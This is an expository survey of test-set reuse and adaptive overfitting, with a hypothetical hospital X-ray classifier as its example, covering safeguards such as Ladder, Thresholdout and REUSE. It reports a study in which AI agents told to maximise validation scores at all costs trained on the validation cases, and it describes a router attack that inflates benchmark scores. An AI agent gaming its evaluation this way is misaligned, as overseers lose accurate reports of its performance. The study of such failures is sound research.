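Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested AI agents that developed models by trial and error. When the agents received only a total validation score, there was no visible overfitting on any of eight datasets. In a second experiment, the agents could see the individual validation cases, and in 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Often the agents had trained on the validation cases, which they couldn't have done with only a total score. The difference between the experiments isn't all due to seeing the cases,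 because the second experiment also told the agents to maximise the validation score at all costs and, for several tasks, used smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels.

Reading errors is still useful. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) recommends asking a clinician to look for patterns in the false positives and false negatives. The tutorial uses the validation set for this, and warns that a group of errors may be too small to support a conclusion. The hospital's radiologists do much the same with the test films instead. The classifier never trains on those films directly, but what the radiologists learn from them influences the training data, the loss function and the alarm threshold.

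The 1,000 films are therefore development data after the first meeting. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the strict view that a test set can never again be a true test set once information from it has reached the person building the model. It adds that a team with several test sets can demote each one to a validation set after using it.

Reviewing only the errors also inflates the score when reviewers correct wrong labels. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 test labels are wrong. The classifier gave the right answer on 20 of these films, which the score counts as errors. On the other 10 it gave the same wrong answer as the label, which the score counts as correct. The team sees 100 errors and an accuracy of 90%, but the classifier actually made 90 errors and its true accuracy is 91%. The radiologists review the 100 apparent errors and correct the 20 wrong labels among them. Every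 correction is right, but the measured accuracy rises to 92%, one point too high, because the other 10 wrong labels remain. Ng accepts this bias in product development but not where a team needs an unbiased measure of accuracy. Removing it requires checking the labels of the 900 apparently correct films too.

### More than one way to be best

A team can limit what it learns from a test set by reporting less. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reports a new result only when a model clearly beats the best so far. They suggest this may also explain why reused test sets sometimes remain reliable, since developers who care only about clear improvements are in effect already following the same rule.

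Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection can fail when a test measures several things at once. Suppose the hospital builds three versions in this order:

| Version | Pneumothoraces missed | Healthy patients with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% |
| B | 18% | 18% |
| C | 30% | 10% |

If both kinds of error count equally, the average error is 20% for A, 18% for B and 20% for C. A scoreboard that shows only new records would leave out C, which is the best version for somebody who cares mainly about false alarms. To be useful to that person too, the scoreboard has to show all three results. Each extra result gives developers another chance to respond to luck in the test data.

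Allouah and Duchi measure the problem by asking how many models in a row can each become the best by a set margin under some weighting of the criteria. They call this number the frontier capacity. With one criterion and a margin of five percentage points, it is at most 21, because an error rate can fall by five points only 20 times. When users can combine criteria in any proportions, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For 36 criteria, they constructed a sequence of 4,096 models, each the best under its own weighting.

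Their main theorem concerns $n_\star$, the number of test cases needed to report the best score accurately for every weighting that users request, however developers respond to earlier results. For $k$ submitted models and $d$ criteria, with the tolerated error and the chance of failure held at small fixed values,

$$n_\star \text{ grows like } \begin{cases} \log k & \text{if } d \text{ stays fixed,} \\ \sqrt{k} & \text{if } d \text{ is at least } C\log k, \end{cases}$$

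where $C$ is a constant. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten. The faster rate is the same as for giving an accurate score to every submitted model, so reporting only the best no longer saves anything. (Even $\sqrt{k}$ assumes that the evaluator blurs the scores with noise. With exact scores, the majority-vote attack forces $n$ to grow in proportion to $k$.) The faster rate applies even if the evaluator only names an approximate winner and never gives a score.

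The theorem describes growth in the worst case and doesn't give the size of $C$, so the owner of a test with five criteria can't use it to work out how many questions to write.

Allouah and Duchi tested whether the effect appears at realistic sizes by attacking saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They chose two real models and created thousands of "routers", each of which uses a random rule to send every question to one model or the other. They could score a router from the stored answers without running either model. A final router then followed the majority vote of the routers that had scored well, as in Blum and Hardt's attack.

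The attacker received one of two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on each criterion, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on one. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, and the researchers repeated each attack 250 times. The score gap is the largest difference during an attack between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. The table shows the 90th percentile of this gap, so one attack in ten had a larger one. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

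| Benchmark | Criteria | Score gap in points, Pareto / scalar | False winners, Pareto / scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.36 / 3.86 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.54 / 7.22 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.62 / 2.00 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 11.93 / 3.48 | 100% / 61% |
| **Average** | | **8.36 / 4.14** | **95% / 49%** |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any of the trials.

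Part of each gap is unrelated to the attack. On HELM Lite, the gap under scalar feedback was two points, even though that feedback almost never gave the attacker any information about the random routers. Those two points probably come from ordinary differences between two finite sets of questions. LiveBench had only 204 reused questions, which helps explain its large gap under both kinds of feedback. The difference in gap between the two kinds of feedback is better evidence of the attack's effect, and it is clear on all four benchmarks. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback released results for about 13,000 random routers per attack.

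As a defence, Allouah and Duchi propose the Frontier Ladder, which extends the Ladder to several criteria. The software keeps a list of published results. For each new model, it looks for the weighting of the criteria under which the model improves most on that list. If the improvement exceeds a margin, the software publishes the model's results with random noise added. Otherwise it publishes nothing new. It has to consider every weighting because a model that looks useless to current users may be the best one for a future user. The software also adds noise to the comparison with the margin, so that no single test case has much influence on what developers learn.

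The guarantee would require well over 100 million test cases for 12 versions, two criteria, a tolerated error of five points and 95% confidence, using the noise setting in the published algorithm. That setting is designed for the proof and is surely far more cautious than necessary, but Allouah and Duchi themselves ask for simpler methods that work with realistic amounts of data. They also tried a margin requirement on the benchmarks. With a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 67% with Pareto feedback and 8% with scalar feedback. Larger margins prevented more false winners but also hid real improvements.

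Allouah and Duchi say that they have shown a vulnerability and that ordinary development may seldom run into it. Their attacker submits thousands of random combinations and isn't trying to build a better model. To find out what happens in practice, researchers would have to trace which comparisons developers acted on, then check the resulting gains on fresh data.

The hospital needs more than one criterion, because the overall score hid the classifier's failures on patients without drains. At 12 versions a year, the theorem's faster rate makes little difference, since $\log 12$ is about 2.5 and $\sqrt{12}$ is about 3.5. The radiologists' monthly reading of the test films is a much bigger problem, because it reveals more than any table of scores would.

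## How much overfitting has been found in practice

Two studies from 2019 found surprisingly little overfitting from repeated use of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most popular test sets in machine learning. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2019, researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, often tuning their models on the same images they used to report results. In the worst case, this much reuse would have made both test sets useless years ago.

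### Rebuilding two famous test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

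This looks like overfitting, but the new images might also just be harder. Recht and colleagues separated the possible causes by splitting the drop into three parts. If $A$ is a model's accuracy on a test set and $P$ is its population score for images of that kind, then

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}}) + (P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}}) + (P_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}}).$$

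Adaptive overfitting would affect $A_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}}$, and a shift in the data would affect $P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}}$. The remaining term is sampling error in the new test set, which is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images.

Nobody can observe $P$, so the researchers compared many models instead. Later models, which came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images, had a larger lead over older models on the new images than on the old ones. If that tuning had inflated their scores, the lead should have shrunk. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. An older ImageNet method that doesn't use deep learning lost 11.0 points on the new images, about the same as the top model's 10.7.

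Recht and colleagues also showed how easily new test data can differ from the original. Crowd workers looked at grids of photographs and picked those that showed a given object. When the researchers chose photographs that workers picked about as often as the original ImageNet images, accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. When they chose the photographs that workers picked most often, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All the photographs had correct labels, so this one detail of the selection procedure changed accuracy by about 14 points.

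As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison would not reveal tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the ranking and the slope would be unchanged. The slopes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a harder test set spreads out models that were bunched together near 100%. The slope on CIFAR-10 could therefore be above 1 even if the later models' scores were slightly inflated.

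### A hundred and twenty competitions

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of shifting data by studying 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Kaggle normally divides each test set at random into a public and a private part, without telling participants which cases are in which. Participants see their score on the public part after every submission, but the scores on the private part, which decide the winner, are released only at the end. Because the split is random, a shift in the data can't explain a difference between the two scores, so the public score minus the private score is an estimate of adaptive overfitting.

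The two scores nearly always agreed. In 29 of the 34 competitions that used accuracy as the measure, the average difference was within about two points in either direction. Even a competition with 35,247 submissions showed no large difference. Roelofs and colleagues also looked at only the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, the public scores of these submissions were inflated by at most about one point.

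There were still traces of adaptation. Differences too large to be explained by chance were more common among the top submissions than among teams' first submissions. But some of these test sets had hundreds of thousands of cases, so even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

The five exceptions matter more for a hospital. In one, the public and private cases were not a proper random split. The other four had very little test data. One had a public set of 90 cases, two had private sets of 100 and 209 cases, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these as adaptive overfitting, partly because small sets give noisy scores and partly because the difference shrank among the best submissions. This is a reasonable judgment about Kaggle in general, but it is less reassuring for a team whose own test set is small. Based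 on the competitions scored by accuracy, they suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum, but note that a reliable recommendation would need broader study.

Kaggle's rules may also discourage overfitting. Participants know that hidden cases will decide the prize, so they have a reason to distrust a lucky public score. The hospital team lacks this incentive because it has no hidden cases.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

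Both 2019 studies examined models that other people had built, whereas *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* reports a controlled experiment with eight kinds of model on each of five benchmarks. Hyperparameters are settings that a practitioner fixes before training, such as how large a step the training program takes at each update.

For each kind of model, the researchers did 30 runs. In every run they divided the data afresh into training, validation and test sets, drew 30 random configurations of hyperparameters, and trained a model with each. They then chose one winner by validation score and one by test score. This took 36,000 models in all. They defined the adaptive overfitting gap as

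$$\Delta = A(\lambda_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}}) - A(\lambda_{\text{val}}, D_{\text{test}}),$$

where $A(\lambda, D)$ is the accuracy on dataset $D$ of the model with configuration $\lambda$. The gap can't be negative, because $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ has the highest test score of the 30. It is zero if both methods choose the same configuration or if their choices tie. The validation and test sets are equal in size and come from the same data, so neither winner should be better than the other on new cases. The average gap is therefore also the average amount by which tuning on the test set inflates the score.

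| Benchmark | Task | Test cases per run | Runs with no gap | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classify pictures | 11,040 | 48.3% | 0.1 |
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 1,763 | 20.0% | 0.6 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 750 | 12.9% | 1.3 |
| MNIST-1D | Classify simplified digits | 736 | 41.2% | 1.1 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 509 | 25.8% | 1.8 |

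When there was no gap, it was nearly always because the same configuration had won on both sets. The average gap was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, but it was small. For 35 of them, it was smaller than the run-to-run noise, measured as the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's test accuracy over the 30 runs. Those 35 include 20 of the 24 combinations in the main experiments, which used CIFAR-10, MRPC and MNIST-1D.

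The gap is more harmful than that comparison suggests. Noise averages out when a team repeats the experiment because it raises some scores and lowers others, but the gap remains because it only raises them.

Tuning every model on the test set barely changed the rankings. The order stayed the same on three benchmarks, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places on each of the other two, and the top model never changed. This stability depends on tuning every model the same way. On RTE, RoBERTa beat DeBERTa by 73.6% to 73.1% when the researchers tuned both language models on validation data. Tuning on the test set raised DeBERTa's score to 74.7%, so it would have appeared to win if only its developers had done this.

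The researchers also scored the CIFAR-10 winners on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned models 86.12%, so tuning on the test set had raised scores on that set without producing worse models. The paper concludes that the practice is relatively benign and encourages researchers to report it openly. That is good advice, but the test-tuned models were no better on new images, so a team with a validation set of similar size has no reason to tune on the test set.

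The experiment tested a mild form of reuse. Random search draws all its configurations without using any scores, so the test results affect only the choice of the winner. A practitioner who studies each score before designing the next version could overfit more. The searches were also short. The researchers repeated one case with 100 configurations and larger datasets and found no gap in 53% of runs, but they did not test much longer searches. No one in the experiment read individual errors, whereas the radiologists do so every month.

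### Research agents with and without the answers

Bertran and colleagues studied longer searches in which each step did depend on earlier scores. Their AI agents did not visibly overfit on any of eight datasets when they saw only a total validation score, even though some searches ran for several hundred rounds.

The researchers suspected that this was because good strategies are simple. To test this, they had another agent compress each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then built a model from the prompt and the training data, without access to the validation set. A prompt that short could hardly describe quirks of the validation cases, so if the original model's success had depended on them, the new model should not have reproduced it.

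At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the rebuilt model's validation result was no more than 5% worse than the original's. Longer prompts of 64 tokens did no better overall. One of them, for judging whether a text is positive or negative, contained little more than the name of a public language model and a few training settings.

However, the 5% margin is generous. At 94% accuracy, it allows a loss of nearly five points. On the sentiment and census datasets, even an agent with a blank prompt did well enough that it would probably have passed. The gene-expression dataset gives better evidence, because blank prompts averaged about 62% accuracy there, while the best strategies reached about 75%.

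Of the 102 checkpoints described earlier, the 38 that overfitted came from agents that could open the validation files and had instructions to maximise the score at all costs. On three of the eight tasks, the researchers changed only the instructions and the access, and the agents still trained on the validation data, so this didn't require small or mislabelled validation sets.

Models rebuilt from prompts of up to 128 tokens could not reproduce the inflated results. They fell short of the original results at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64. A team could check its own work the same way by asking a colleague to rebuild the model from a short description, though this means training it again.

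### Why the overfitting was mild

Large test sets alone explain much of why little overfitting has been found. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated how many models researchers could score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with 95% confidence that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, if they fixed all the models in advance. For models of typical accuracy, the standard union bound allows 257,397.

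Mania and colleagues explain the limited overfitting by the similarity between models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. As with the correlated versions in the earlier example, this similarity reduces how much chance can inflate the best test score.

Taking this similarity into account allows about four times as many models with the same guarantee. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models, this is equivalent to narrowing it by only about 4%. The practical benefit can be larger. An agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would reduce the top scorer's expected advantage by about a third.

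The hyperparameter experiment fits this explanation. If the 30 models in a CIFAR-10 run had been equally good and independent, the winner's test score would have been about half a point too high. It was actually too high by about a quarter of that. On MRPC, the winner's score was 1.3 points too high, compared with the 2.7 expected under the same assumptions. The difference is probably due in part to the models' similarity, and also to some configurations really being better than others, which reduced the effect of luck on which model won.

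Another explanation is that a short description can't contain much information about a particular test set. There are only $2^k$ descriptions of $k$ bits, so the union bound applies to every model with such a description, including any that researchers found by looking at test scores. The error in a model's test score is then at most on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples.

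Arora and Zhang (2021) turned this into a practical estimate in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*. They imagine an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created, and who knows everything people knew before then and nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the number of bits this referee needs to reproduce the result. The description can name any older technique but must explain newer ones in full, because those may have become popular by doing well on this test set.

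Arora and Zhang described ResNet-152, an ImageNet model, in between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they measured English text and whether they treated an earlier model as already known to the referee. The correct label was missing from the model's five best guesses on 4.49% of the test images. They bounded the true error rate at 7.39% for the shortest description and 9.49% for the longest, so overfitting could have lowered the measured error by at most about five points. On the rebuilt ImageNet set, top-five accuracy fell by an average of 8.2 points across models, which is further evidence that harder images caused at least part of the fall.

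Short descriptions offer much less protection against overfitting when the test set is small. With 1,000 films, the same calculation for a 426-bit description gives a margin of about 39 points. Even a one-sentence change can overfit if it is based on a few cases. The lower alarm threshold for portable films is easy to describe, but half of its apparent benefit at the invented hospital was luck. Rebuilding the classifier from a short description would reproduce that mistake.

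Blum and Hardt suggested that developers are protected from overfitting because they pay attention only to clear improvements. Bertran and colleagues tested something similar by telling agents only whether each model had beaten the best so far. These agents did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw exact scores, so the extra detail wasn't needed to find good models. But the agents that saw exact scores didn't visibly overfit either, so restricted feedback can't be what protected them.

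Recht and colleagues found little reason in their results to prefer one explanation over another, and Mania and colleagues expect that several contribute. All of these explanations depend on how people normally develop models, so they may not apply to a deliberate attack like Allouah and Duchi's.

### Where published scores have misled people

Reported gains held up less well in metric learning, which trains models to place similar images close together. Over four years, papers in this field reported great advances, often more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave and colleagues found that most of these papers used no validation set. They tested the methods again under equal conditions, choosing settings by cross-validation, which rotates the validation role among parts of the training data. Most methods then performed similarly, and the researchers called the real improvement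 over time "marginal at best".

Test-set tuning was only one reason that metric learning papers overstated their progress. Some papers had compared a new method on a better network with old methods on a worse one. On a dataset of bird photographs, changing the network alone could raise accuracy from 41.1% to 51.1% before any metric learning took place. Musgrave and colleagues showed that the reported progress was mostly not real, but their results do not show how much of it came from reusing test sets.

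Choosing which scores to publish can also inflate results on language-model leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of providers test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale, a lead that corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

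Some of a gain like this can be real, because the variants may differ in quality. But the researchers also submitted models to the live site and found that private variants could give a provider an advantage even when the underlying models were identical. That advantage is pure luck, which the provider gets by choosing the best of several noisy scores and hiding the others. This differs from the overfitting on ImageNet because voters keep supplying new questions, so there is no fixed set of cases to learn.

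Public test questions make it possible to inflate scores much more crudely, by training a model on them. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrates this by deliberately training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on benchmark data. It scored 96.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while the best model on the leaderboard used for comparison scored 80.9%. Training on a test is different from repeatedly consulting its results, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell which has happened.

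### Small test sets labelled by experts

The reassuring results come mostly from overall scores on large test sets. Specialists' time is expensive, so the sets they label are often small, and the cases that matter most may be a small fraction of those. None of these studies followed a team of experts who read the same errors month after month, so any estimate of the risk at the invented hospital has to rely on the most similar experiments.

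The hyperparameter experiment gives a rough idea of how much overfitting might inflate the overall score. The average gap was 0.6 points with 1,763 test cases and 1.3 points with 750, so choosing the best of 30 random configurations on 1,000 films might add about one point. Inspecting the model's errors could add more, as in the earlier example of 20 proposed fixes.

The result for pneumothoraces without a drain is far less reliable, because the test set has only 20 of them. Suppose the team builds 12 versions that would each detect half of these cases in new patients, and keeps the one that detects the most in the test set. If the versions' results are independent, the winner will detect 13 or 14 of the 20 on average, which makes its detection rate look about 18 percentage points better than it is. If the results have a correlation of 0.9, the inflation is still about six points. It would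 be larger if the test set included several films from the same patient, as with the seven people on Kaggle, because there would be fewer independent cases than films.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable, and suggest that shifts in the data may be a more pressing problem. They may well be right about the hospital's overall score, because one point of inflation is small compared with how far a chest X-ray model's AUC can fall on another dataset. But in the score for patients without drains, luck alone could make a useless change look like a major improvement.

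## Limiting and accounting for access to the test set

The hospital team needs test results to decide whether a new version is good enough to use, but it can limit how much each result reveals. If developers receive one of only a few possible answers each time, they can respond in only a limited number of ways, and the union bound can cover every model they might have built. Most methods for reusing a test set safely rest on this idea. They differ in what developers see, how many labelled cases the guarantee requires, and when that guarantee fails.

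### A few coarse signals

Hubis and colleagues built ease.ml/meter, a system for teams that work much like the hospital's, where developers study a model's errors, propose a fix and build the next version. Developers can read the validation set but not the test set, which the software encrypts. Labellers, who supply the correct answers, can read both.

Before development starts, the developers choose how many versions they want to test, how much error they will tolerate and what chance of failure they will accept. The software calculates how many test cases the labellers must provide. It then scores each new version on the validation and test sets and reports only which of a few ranges the gap between the two scores falls into, for example 0 to 5 points. A large gap means the developers have overfitted the validation set and should consider replacing it. Up to the accepted chance of failure,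 the software guarantees that every version's test score is within the tolerated error of its population score.

The required size comes from counting possible histories, as in Blum and Hardt's tree. With five signals, the tree has five branches at each step instead of 1,001. Over ten new versions, the number of possible models is

$$5 + 5^2 + \dots + 5^{10} \approx 12.2 \text{ million}.$$

The union bound has to cover them all. For an error of one point and a 1% chance of failure, the team needs

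$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2 \times 12.2 \text{ million} / 0.01)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 108{,}000.$$

Hubis and colleagues compare this with other ways of testing ten versions to the same standard:

| Way of testing | Labelled test cases |
|---|---|
| A fresh test set for each version | 380,000 |
| One test set, one of five signals for each version | 108,000 |
| One test set, only the worst signal so far | 66,000 |
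| One test set, versions that don't depend on any test result | 38,000 |

Reporting only the worst signal so far reduces the number of test cases needed. That signal can never improve, so there are 3,002 possible models instead of 12.2 million. However, developers learn little about a new version unless its gap is the worst yet.

The tolerated error has by far the largest effect on the cost. At five points instead of one, 108,000 cases become about 4,300.

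Hubis and colleagues also calculate a saving when two developers share the work without discussing their signals. Relying on this saving looks unsafe if the second developer starts from the first one's finished model, as in their example, because that model already depends on the first developer's signals.

Once the developers have tested the planned number of versions, the labellers prepare a new test set. The developers get the old one and can read every case in it, since nobody will use it to estimate performance again. Retiring test sets would suit the hospital because the radiologists would get a regular supply of errors to study without opening the current test set.

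The guarantee fails if the kind of data changes over time or if labellers tell developers about the test cases. The method also needs new labelled cases whenever a test set is used up, and Hubis and colleagues acknowledge that getting them is often impossible in medicine.

### Noisy answers and a budget

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a way to give developers a numerical score that reveals very little about the test set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, handles each new version as follows:

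1. Score the version on the training data and on the test set.
2. Take a threshold, such as four points, and add random noise to it.
3. If the two scores differ by less than this, return the training score.
4. If they differ by more, return the test score with random noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Developers who haven't overfitted the training data therefore learn only that their training and test scores roughly agree. The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, meaning that replacing any single test case would hardly change the probability of any answer. A model built from such answers can't depend much on particular test cases, so it can't overfit them much.

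Dwork and colleagues demonstrated both the overfitting and how Thresholdout prevents it on artificial data, with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then classified cases by a vote of the 500 most strongly correlated. This classifier scored above 63% on the reused test set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, there was essentially no overfitting to the test set. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout.

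The formal guarantee is extremely expensive. For $k$ versions, a budget of $B$, a tolerated error $e$ and a chance of failure $d$, the theorem's simpler condition works out at

$$n \ge \frac{1536\,B \ln(4k/d)}{e^2}.$$

For 12 versions, a budget of five, an error of five points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires 21 million test cases. Twelve fresh test sets would take about 14,800 in total. By these formulas, reuse needs fewer cases than fresh sets only if the team tests more than about 3,000 versions for each unit of budget. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant to be applied directly, and they used looser ones in their experiments. Thresholdout can evidently work with far fewer cases than the theorem requires, but the guarantee does not then apply, and the team is relying on the experiments.

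The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an experiment with Thresholdout on a relatively small test set. Researchers repeatedly modified and retrained five kinds of model and tested every version on the same cases. Ordinary reuse of the test set substantially inflated the AUC. Thresholdout reduced the inflation but made the reported values more uncertain.

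Thresholdout also works poorly for some models. A large neural network may get nearly every training film right but only 90% of new ones. The difference would exceed the threshold every time, and the budget would soon run out. Under the theorem, developers can replace the training score with another estimate, so a hospital could use the validation score. It would then use its budget only when the validation and test scores differed by more than the threshold, and that difference is close to what ease.ml/meter reports.

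The same paper describes a simpler algorithm, SparseValidate, that answers yes-or-no questions about the test set and stops after a set number of yeses. The hospital could ask each month, "Does the classifier miss more than half of the pneumothoraces without a drain?" With 12 questions and one permitted yes, there are at most 12 possible sequences of answers before the last question, so the chance of a misleading yes to that question is at most 12 times what it would be if the team had fixed the model in advance. Unlike Thresholdout, SparseValidate doesn't give a corrected score when something is wrong.

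### Reporting only improvements

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, in which people mainly want to know the best score so far. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed margin, only if a model beats the last published score by more than that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin is 2.5 points, the published score can improve only about 40 times, however many models people submit.

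Counting the possible sequences of published scores gives a limit on the error in the best one. With 100,000 test cases, 10,000 submissions and 95% confidence, the limit is about eight points for any strategy. The majority-vote attack described earlier, with 10,000 random guessers on the same test set, would inflate an exactly reported score by about ten points, but against the Ladder it gains much less than the limit. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's score stayed within the range that chance alone would produce among so many random guesses.

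In the worst case, the Ladder's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of test cases, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for models fixed in advance.

The margin is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version with no settings to choose. It publishes a score if the model beats the previous best by more than $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the two models. This means the number of extra correct answers must exceed roughly the square root of the number of films that only one of the two models gets right.

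This would have helped the hospital team, whose worthless fixes each changed the classifier's answers on 20 borderline films at random. When the team kept every version that scored higher, it gained an average of 1.8 correct answers a month by luck. The Ladder's rule requires a gain of at least six correct answers, which lowers that average to about 1.0. After a year, the test score would be just over one point too high instead of about two. But the rule carries no guarantee. Blum and Hardt call their use of the significance test primarily heuristic, because the test treats each model as independent of the test set and does not account for repeated testing.

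They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's own, so withholding small improvements did little harm. The replay couldn't show much benefit, though, because little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

The Ladder's protection weakens if one participant opens several accounts, because each account receives its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A hospital would have the same problem if several groups tested related models separately and then compared results. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that compares each submission with the whole leaderboard instead of the participant's previous best. Allouah and Duchi showed that the protection also weakens when a test has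 several criteria.

Bertran and colleagues reduce the feedback to a single bit. The developer submits a model and learns only whether it beat the best so far. Before starting, the team fixes a maximum number of queries, $T$, and a maximum number of improvements, after which the process stops. To identify the model that made the $j$-th improvement, it's enough to know which submissions made the first $j$ improvements. The first submission always counts as one, so there are at most

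$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

possible histories. If $d_j$ is the part of the total failure chance set aside for that improvement, the margin of error is

$$e_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/d_j)}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 test cases, 50 queries, seven improvements and 95% confidence overall, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model, 3.9 for the fourth improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. For classifiers whose accuracy is well above 50%, a sharper calculation can roughly halve these figures. On five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues obtained margins between about 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the actual differences from held-out data were within those margins.

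The agents did as well with this feedback as with exact scores. A developer who wants to know how much a change helped can still use the validation set. The bound fails, however, if the model has information about the test cases from another source. For example, a language model may have been trained on them, or a developer may start from a published model whose training data included them.

### Testing only whether a change is an improvement

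Some teams don't need an accurate score for every version and only want to avoid adopting changes that make the model worse. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study this problem for AI agents that repeatedly modify an AI system and use a fixed benchmark to decide which changes to keep. Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which change, if any, has been adopted. It guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that every adopted change improves performance on new tasks of the same kind.

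The software compares a candidate with the current system on the tasks that exactly one of them gets right. If there are $M$ such tasks and the candidate is no better than the current system, it wins each with a probability of at most one half. The chance that it wins at least $n_+$ of them is then at most

$$P\bigl(\text{Bin}(M, \tfrac12) \ge n_+\bigr),$$

which is the chance of getting at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ tosses of a fair coin. The software adopts the candidate only if this chance is small enough.

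How small it must be depends on how many histories could have led to the comparison. Suppose the agent proposes $K$ candidates in each round. If there have been $p$ adoptions before round $t$, they could have happened in $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ ways. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the total error budget $\alpha$ into allowances of

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

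The factors $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ ensure that the allowances for all possible comparisons add up to no more than $\alpha$. The software uses part of each allowance for the coin-toss test and the rest for a running lower estimate of the total improvement, which the agent doesn't see.

The test becomes much stricter over time. Suppose the hospital tests one candidate a month with a total budget of 5% and uses half of each allowance on the coin-toss test. A new version changes 40 films from wrong to right or the reverse. In the first month, at least 29 of those changes must be improvements for the version to pass, compared with at least 37 in the twelfth month, after three adoptions.

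Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a dataset of forest cover types. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and the software tested them on the same 2,000 or 10,000 cases. They used another 50,000 cases to estimate each change's real effect, and repeated the experiment 30 times for each test set size. The table shows four of the eight methods they compared, with results for 2,000 cases before those for 10,000.

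| Rule for adopting a change | Real improvement by the end (points) | Adoptions per run | False improvements in all 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest scorer if it beats the current system | 7.04 / 7.19 | 13.0 / 14.2 | 75 / 71 |
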